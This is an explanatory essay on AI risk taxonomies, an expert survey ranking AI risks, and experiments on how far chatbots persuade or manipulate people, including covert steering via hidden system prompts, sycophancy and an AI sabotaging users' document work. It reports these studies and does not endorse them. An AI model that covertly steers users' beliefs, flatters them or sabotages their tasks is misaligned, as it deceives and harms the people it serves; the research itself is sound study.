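Hendrycks and colleagues consider unchecked AI races the likeliest route to an existential catastrophe. They imagine military leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back, and a 10% chance of human extinction if they go ahead. If going ahead removed all danger of defeat, it would make sense to anyone who thought extinction less than about ten times as bad as losing (0.99 ÷ 0.10 = 9.9). But the rival will probably go ahead too. If that left each side with an even chance of defeat, going ahead would cut the leaders' risk of losing by only 49 percentage points, and would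 make sense only if extinction were less than about five times as bad. Many people would say extinction is far worse than that, but leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may disagree and go ahead.

Concentration of power fits the scheme less well. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under malicious use, but they also describe how it could begin with good intentions, when a government that fears terrorists keeps powerful AI in the hands of a trusted few who then become impossible to remove. Their remedies for malicious use include restricting access to the most dangerous models. They recognise that this could concentrate power and ask for a balance, but a government that treated the four sources as separate problems could easily make one worse while solving another.

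### Sorting by accountability

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) ask whose actions led to a harm, whether those people were acting as a unified group, and whether they did it deliberately. They arrange the answers in a decision tree with six endpoints, a method safety engineers use to make sure they cover every possible failure.

| Type | One of their examples | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
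| Diffusion of responsibility | Automated companies trade among themselves until people cannot stop them | An institution that monitors how algorithms interact worldwide |
| Bigger impact than expected | A popular advice bot leads whole groups of friends to quit their jobs | Systems that act more cautiously as more people use them |
| Worse impact than expected | An email assistant learns that anxious people use it more | Measuring benefit to users separately from use |
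| Wilful indifference | A company ignores staff who warn that its profitable product harms users | Outside audits, and AI that auditors can understand |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals refit delivery drones to carry explosives | Software that is hard to take apart and alter |
| State weaponisation | Armies build drones capable of mass killing | AI that helps states to negotiate or to share control of powerful systems |

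Critch and Russell acknowledge that a classification can cover every harm without being useful, as it would if it sorted harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their scheme is useful mainly because it includes diffusion of responsibility. Yampolskiy's grid misses this because he assumed that a system's creators share one intention, and there may be no shared intention when several companies' systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms together wiped over a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, and no single firm was responsible.

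Some of the remedies are much less developed than the diagnosis. Critch and Russell call AI peacemaking a long shot, and one of their stories shows how it could go wrong. In the story, governments come to depend on mediation software because they like how it settles their small disputes. Meanwhile, its agreements grow more convoluted, trade declines and wars become more frequent.

### One arms race, several remedies

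Suppose two rival states are each building an air-defence system that uses AI to identify and shoot down aircraft. Each believes the other's will be ready by spring, so both cut their testing from two years to six months. One of the systems then destroys an airliner.

| Scheme | Where the case belongs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, accident | The software misread the aircraft | Improve and test the software |
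| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, misuse | Nowhere, unless someone meant to hit an airliner | Punish offenders and restrict access |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, structure | Each state hurried because the other did | Agree on limits that bind both |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race, and organisational risk inside the ministry | International coordination, safety rules and audits |
| Critch and Russell | State weaponisation, or diffusion of responsibility if the two systems set each other off | Negotiation and shared control, or joint monitoring of how the systems interact |

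Better testing is the easiest remedy to start, because either state can do it without asking the other. But testing takes time, and each government thinks it has none to spare. The repaired system would go back into the same race, and the next system might get only three months of testing.

Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage. If rival governments both reason this way, each one's restraint depends on its guess about what the other will do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore want shared norms and institutions. These would need a common definition of the problem, agreement on what is unacceptable, a technical way to monitor compliance and a credible punishment for violations. A legislature can impose such rules on everyone in a country at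 once, but no authority can impose them on two rival states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that countries still agreed on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol.

The structural account best explains why both states cut their testing, but its remedy is the hardest to obtain. A sensible government would improve its testing anyway and use the airliner as an argument for talks.

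### How 272 experts rated the risks

None of these schemes ranks the dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to rank them with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study used 24 categories of risk from the database by Slattery and colleagues.

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The organisers emailed people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and accepted volunteers. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or through nominations, 163 took part. Only nine of the 272 reported working for a leading AI company, and 79% of those who gave a region were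 in Europe or North America.

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the first, experts gave ratings and could add reasons. Before each later round, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. About four-fifths completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

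Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each seemed by 2030. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or losses of $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or an intangible equivalent such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

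They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make reasonable and cost-effective efforts. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
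|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The order within the five means little, since the severity scores are almost identical and the intervals overlap. Experts thought that modest efforts would more than halve the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics (races between companies or states), but would reduce the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse. Another thought that developers could easily reduce competition among themselves,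 for instance by forming a jointly owned insurance company and policing each other through it, but was less certain about races between countries. The estimated reduction for competitive dynamics may therefore not apply to military races.

Manipulation is harder to find in these results because it is split across several categories. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI generates or spreads inadvertently, so its place in the top five doesn't show how experts rate propaganda. Deliberate influence campaigns share a category with mass surveillance. Targeted manipulation of individuals comes under fraud, and an AI's own powers of persuasion count as a dangerous capability. Influence campaigns and surveillance fell outside the top five for severity, but when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that most concerned them, 22.1% chose that category. Only weapons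 and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%) were chosen more often.

The experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to these harms, and assigned most of the responsibility for preventing them to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues see two dangers in this. A developer that slows down for safety bears the disadvantages alone while everyone else shares the benefit, and when responsibility is spread over many organisations, none of them may take it.

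### What the ratings can show

A 21% rating is an average of experts' personal probabilities, not an observed frequency, because nobody has a set of comparable cases to count. The interval around it shows how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts. A larger panel would narrow that interval but wouldn't correct any mistake they all shared.

The experts probably share some mistakes, because they work in one field, read much of the same research, sometimes nominated each other, and read each other's comments after the first round. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 272 people working separately. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated the risks in their own speciality. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and cite research in which subject experts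 gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but the tournaments used much stricter definitions of catastrophe than the survey, with one requiring 800 million deaths, so we can't tell from the gap who is right.

"Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of harms here. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even in a world that was flourishing overall. Another counted fraud of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently because it would total $100 billion over five years. Neither case resembles a million deaths or a global catastrophe in the usual sense. Experts gave one combined rating for all kinds of harm, so we can't tell how much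 of any percentage reflects financial losses, deaths or lost freedom.

The categories also overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one expert raised the scores for competitive dynamics because races lead to other disasters. Under business as usual, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Those risks plainly aren't independent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be calculated as at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall chance.

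The study is better evidence of which harms experts prioritize than of how likely those harms are. The experts rated concentrated power and reckless competition roughly level with weapons, and they expected ordinary precautions to help with all of them. But they answered in autumn 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody asked them which precautions would work.

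## How far can an AI persuade or manipulate one person?

Saeri and colleagues counted an AI's own ability to persuade people as a dangerous capability. Researchers have tested this ability in three large sets of experiments with a total of about 100,000 participants. A conversation of about nine minutes typically moved people's political opinions by nine points on a hundred-point scale, and other conversations got people to sign petitions or risk a little money. Much of this influence seems to have come from ordinary argument, so it is hard to tell how much was manipulation.

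### Four kinds of influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion gives the person facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to reject both. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. Deception is a type of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion removes options, so it doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

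One experiment used two fictional investment funds. The steady fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more. Suppose a saver with £1,000 asks a chatbot which to choose, and the chatbot's owner earns a higher commission on the risky fund.

The chatbot could persuade the saver rationally by describing both funds' good and bad years, disclosing the commission, and arguing that someone who won't need the money for thirty years can afford some losses. It would be manipulating the saver if it asked what sort of parent leaves their children so little, because it would be using guilt instead of an argument. Claiming that the risky fund had never had a losing year would be deception. If the app locked the saver's account until the money went into the risky fund, that would be coercion.

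Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If guilt pushes the saver into the risky fund and the market then rises, the saver ends the year £250 richer, but the chatbot has still harmed the process by interfering with their judgement. Conversely, a saver who took honest advice could lose £250 in a bad year, which is a harm only in the outcome.

Real advice is often harder to classify. The chatbot might list three true advantages of the risky fund and leave out the losses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The hidden commission at least counts against this chatbot, because rational persuasion requires the persuader to be open about its goals.

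### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end. Between the two ratings, most participants talked to one of 19 language models told to argue for a particular side, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the experiments covered 707 issues.

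The average conversation moved opinions 9.4 points further than the control condition did, so a person who would otherwise have rated a statement 40 out of 100 might rate it 49. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the same share remained after the average conversation, a nine-point shift would shrink to three or four points.

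The experiments compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a "reward model" (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

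Post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training, mattered more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points that the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. Among commercial models generally, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness, perhaps because each company post-trains its models differently.

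The reward model was a second AI, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the person reading it. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference, and the reward model added only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. Even so, a group without a large budget could plausibly build a chatbot as persuasive as a leading company's model from the previous year.

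Personalisation made little difference, despite widespread worry about messages tailored to each voter. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and others also got details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than a point. Bengio and colleagues report mixed results from other studies, some of which found an effect of about three points and others little or none. These results don't show how persuasive an AI could be if it had a year of someone's private conversations, which contain far more than a few demographic details.

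### Facts, true and false

Of eight persuasion strategies, simply telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive. Political campaigners favour moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on personal experiences, but both did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

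In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions asked for information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The link between claims and persuasion is less certain across the eight strategies, where the correlation was 0.76 with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

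Most of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals on a sample, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to provide information. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points for those who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

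The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. False claims also had no additional persuasive effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones and adds inaccurate ones.

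This kind of influence doesn't fit the four categories well. It resembles rational persuasion in that the chatbot offers reasons and evidence, but a saver who hears 25 facts about a fund in nine minutes can't check them, and if nine or ten are wrong, the saver has little reliable information to reason from. It isn't clearly deception either if nobody set out to create false beliefs, though the effect on the saver could be much the same.

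People can do most of this too. Bengio and colleagues conclude that in experiments AI is usually at least as persuasive as non-experts and can match experts in written text. In one experiment with trivia questions, talking to an AI changed beliefs by 17 points, compared with 9 for talking to another person. In another, AI-written propaganda moved readers by 21 points, slightly less than the 23 points for real covert propaganda. The same ability can also do good. A short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months.

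### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether conversations with AI change what people do, not just the opinions they give in surveys. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part more than once. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

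The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also led people to donate more to those organisations, but this effect was smaller. In the first experiment, participants donated an extra 4.9% of a bonus payment, or about eight pence.

How much a conversation changed people's opinions poorly predicted whether it got them to act. The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and those that most increased support for a petition were no better at getting signatures (the correlation was 0.05). In the second, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18. The fact-heavy strategy was among the best at changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the other strategies raised it the most,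 by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act.

This may be because the two effects happen in different people. Opinions moved mostly among participants who didn't already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who did. Someone who already supports nuclear disarmament needs a push to sign, rather than 25 facts about warheads. Political campaigners call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation.

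Most earlier studies measured only opinions. Their estimates of opinion change still stand, but their comparisons may not carry over to behaviour. Evidence that personalisation barely changes opinions, for example, doesn't show that it barely changes votes. The 2025 finding that facts are the most effective means of persuasion therefore applies to attitudes, and someone trying to get supporters to a demonstration might do better with another approach. Hackenburg and colleagues want future studies to measure behaviour directly.

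The missing correlation is weak evidence because, with only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The fact-heavy strategy's poor result is stronger evidence because it comes from a direct comparison.

The similarity between strategies also suggests that technique accounts for only part of the effect. People in the control group never discussed the petition, so some of the extra signatures may have come simply from spending seven minutes on the subject. In that case, the main difficulty outside the study would be getting people's attention, since the researchers paid people to talk and a stranger's chatbot would have to hold their interest without payment. Signing a petition also takes less commitment than voting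 against one's own party, so the 19.7-point effect is not a forecast for elections.

### Do manipulative tricks work?

Neither of those studies separated manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues tried to do so in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In each country, they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

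Participants stated a view, for instance on how to divide money between the two funds, and then learned more about the choice. A third of them read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more into the risky fund. Under "explicit steering", the model was also told to use particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", it had the same goal but was not told to manipulate, and it was forbidden to deceive people or invent information. The two conditions show how much a model manipulates people when instructed to and how much it does so when given only a persuasive goal.

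The table gives the share of people who started on the opposite side and ended up on the side the model or the cards favoured, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was far better than the cards on finance and clearly better on public policy. Some of this carried over into behaviour. In the finance experiments, people could keep a small bonus, worth about a dollar in the United States, or stake it on the strategy they had chosen. Of those who had read the cards, 52% staked at least some of it, compared with 60% under non-explicit steering and 62% under explicit steering. (There was no real investment, as the researchers explained afterwards.)

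On health, where people chose between two food supplements, the model beat the cards only when told to manipulate. Those cards contained invented customer reviews, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. People also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. An AI's persuasiveness on one subject is evidently a poor guide to its persuasiveness on another. Participants in India were more willing than those in other countries to act on health and policy, although their existing views strengthened less.

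A second AI checked the public policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering, and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, when the model was not told to manipulate. Yet the share of people who switched sides was not significantly different, at 49% under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering.

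One explanation is that some tactics backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, but they were associated with less change in participants' views. Blaming an out-group, or casting doubt on the people and media a participant relied on, was associated with more change. A simple count of cues weights them all equally.

But the study didn't assign individual cues at random, so the correlations could mislead. The model might have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and its failure. The model also made ordinary arguments under both kinds of steering, and the study counted every change of mind, whatever had caused it. The second AI's counts are also rough, since it was right about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of harder ones.

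A developer therefore can't test for manipulation just by counting manipulative tactics or just by measuring how much people change their minds. User ratings wouldn't help much either. On public policy, people rated the model's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 when it was told to manipulate them and 4.25 when it wasn't.

### Flattery and dependence

In all these experiments, someone chose a goal and the AI pursued it in a single conversation. Everyday influence is often slower and may have no goal.

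Flattery is the simplest case. Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it tends to give answers that fit the user's stated views rather than the facts. Developers can encourage this by accident, because they train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people may rate an answer more highly for agreeing with them. If the saver already likes the risky fund, a sycophantic chatbot will probably praise the choice, and the saver will leave more confident without having learned anything. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which AI products optimised for engagement reinforced harmful beliefs.

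A writing assistant can have a similar effect without anyone arguing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with an AI that suggested text with a particular slant. Their opinions moved 13 points towards the slant, and fewer than 30% noticed it. This shift was larger than the average political conversation produced, although the two experiments used different measures.

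People can also come to depend on an AI emotionally. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users and 0.03% of messages. Bengio and colleagues report that 700 million people use ChatGPT each week, so 0.15% would be about a million people. About 0.07% of weekly users, or 490,000 people, showed possible signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. These are OpenAI's estimates from its own data, not diagnoses, and they can't show that ChatGPT caused the problems, because people who are already vulnerable tend to use AI more.

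AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, have tens of millions of users. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that companions reduce loneliness, or that they have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The effects may differ between users, and there are few long-term studies. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity, which doesn't suggest that most are in distress.

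Dependence matters for persuasion because it creates trust and keeps people talking. Recent research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues suggests that people find an AI more persuasive when they have used it for longer and in more personal ways. The hard part in the petition experiments was getting people's attention, which a companion AI already has. Many companies have begun to put sponsored content into AI conversations. The saver might ignore an unfamiliar chatbot that recommended the risky fund, but listen to one they had talked to every evening for a year. Nobody has tested this at scale, and it would be hard to do so ethically.

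Relying on an AI for information is risky even for people who feel no affection for it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. In a much smaller one, 108 people worked for half an hour on tasks involving 40,000-word documents while an AI tried to sabotage them, and their error rate rose by 40 percentage points. They had money at stake, but checking the AI would have meant reading the documents.

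### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, break the main ban into four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
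3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities that come from people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

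The main ban is broad in some ways. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, but the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban also covers unintended manipulation. A model that learned manipulative habits from its training data or from users' feedback could fall under the ban if its provider hadn't taken suitable precautions. For this reason, the ban could in principle cover flattery.

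The fourth condition is the difficult one because the Act never defines "significant harm". The Commission wants authorities to judge each case by how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Suppose the chatbot falsely tells two people that the risky fund has never had a losing year. One loses £50 and forgets about it, while the other, a pensioner, loses their life savings. The pensioner's loss looks far more like significant harm.

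AI companions raise the same problem. In the Commission's examples, the ban may cover a companion that makes users emotionally dependent and could drive some to suicide, but it doesn't cover one whose human-like manner keeps users engaged without causing unhealthy attachment. A developer may not know which kind it has built until people have used the companion for months.

Political manipulation fits the ban least well. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and treats harm to society mainly as something that may accompany them. A nine-point shift in opinion doesn't make a voter ill, injured or poorer. The Commission also wants the effect on individuals to be "always material and significant in each case". A chatbot could therefore shift a million votes without clearly harming any single voter enough to trigger the ban.

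Akbulut and colleagues count the process of manipulation as a harm in its own right, both because an attempt can hurt people whether or not it works and because a model's behaviour is what developers can reliably observe before its release. When the team measures outcomes, it includes changes well short of significant harm, because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers and because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

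There is still a case for the threshold. Without it, the ban might catch a chatbot that used subliminal messages to help people stop smoking, or a training exercise that sent employees fake phishing emails. Regulators might also have to judge an enormous number of sales pitches. The Commission argues that the ban should be read narrowly because the fines are so high. That seems reasonable for an outright prohibition, but it leaves other rules to deal with harms that are small for each person and large in total.

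One candidate is the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, "harmful manipulation" is one of four risks that companies following the code must always assess. The code defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition doesn't require significant harm to any individual, so the million voters would count. It also singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, which fits the experimental evidence better than its emphasis on personalisation does.

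The word "strategic" makes it less suitable for flattery, which may have no strategy behind it. The code is also voluntary, and this chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so it probably wouldn't cover the small open model that Hackenburg and colleagues made as persuasive as GPT-4o. Article 5 would still apply, since it has no exemption for open-source systems, but a regulator would have to find whoever was running the model and then show significant harm.

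## Can AI manipulate a whole society?

In most of the experiments on single conversations, researchers paid people to take part. To change a whole society, an AI would also have to reach a large part of it, and people would have to go on believing what they heard after talking to friends and watching the news. AI could affect a whole society in three main ways, none of which requires AI much better than today's. A company could secretly steer a chatbot that millions of people already use. Outsiders could flood public debate with invented people and false stories. Or fakes could become so common that people stop trusting real evidence, even if no particular fake fools them.

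### A company steers its own chatbot

In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate the common fear that the few companies behind popular chatbots could steer what millions of people believe. A company could do this by retraining the model or, more simply, by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

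Grok's remarks were too blatant to go unnoticed. A subtler attempt would fail with some people at every step. After the company adds a hidden instruction, a user has to raise a relevant subject, and the chatbot has to make its argument without arousing suspicion. The user then has to accept the argument and still hold the new opinion when it matters, for instance on election day.

To find out how many, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group of 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to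 persuade them. Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, of the kind studied in earlier experiments.

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to argue against the participant's existing view of UBI in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

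Even so, the chatbot's message often didn't reach participants. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had come across any mention of UBI. The researchers then showed every participant an economic news story and suggested conversation topics, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot brought up UBI in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations.

The table shows how far each method moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are.

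| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Position on a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on attitudes only just reached statistical significance, and the one-point shift on the monthly payment could easily be zero.

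Lack of exposure explains only part of this. Among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many covert arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert arguments were also short, typically with 54 words on UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Hidden persuasion can evidently work if people spend a whole conversation on the subject. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media, a similar hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

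The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among participants who had an opening for UBI in the last day before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. That group may differ from the rest, but the result suggests that people forgot some of what they heard. The researchers cancelled a second survey that would have shown how long the effects lasted. In the British experiments, the GPT-4o conversations kept about 40% of their effect after a month. If the effect of the open conversation faded as much, it would be about 0.14, still four times the covert one.

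Participants partly noticed the steering. They rated the steered chatbot as slightly more biased and more persuasive than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would persuade more people but also drive more of them away. They concede that a determined company could do better than they did, for example by training the model to persuade instead of only instructing it. But they chose an unusually easy subject and paid people to keep talking, so a company trying to change views on abortion would probably do worse.

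### How many votes could that move?

The total effect of persuasion is roughly its reach multiplied by its effect on each person it reaches. Suppose 2% of voters have an open, persuasive conversation about a ballot proposal, and it persuades 21% of them to switch sides. In an electorate of a million, 20,000 people have the conversation and 4,200 switch, or about 0.4% of the electorate. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the gap changes by 8,400 votes. That would reverse a result of 49.7% to 50.3%, but not one of 49% to 51%.

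Most of the assumptions behind this calculation increase the estimated effect. The 21-point figure comes from conversations in which the chatbot argued against people's existing views, or picked a side for the few who had none. If half of the 2% already agreed with the chatbot, the total shift would fall to about 0.2 points. The calculation also assumes that the effect lasts until election day, that survey answers become votes, and that nobody argues back. It treats people who discuss politics with chatbots as being as easy to persuade as the participants were, but they are probably more interested in politics than most people and have firmer opinions.

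The 2% is only an illustration, but surveys give some idea of the real number. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If all of them had had a persuasive conversation, the shift would be about 1.7 points on the same generous assumptions. But most political questions to chatbots are factual, such as when the election is. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only one in ten thousand asked for a voting recommendation.

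Covert persuasion has a much weaker effect on each person, but it could reach everyone who uses the chatbot. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of American adults use chatbots. If a quarter of voters used one company's chatbot and it moved them by one point, the average shift across all voters would be 0.25 points, not far below the result for open conversations. This is a rough guess because the one-point estimate is so uncertain.

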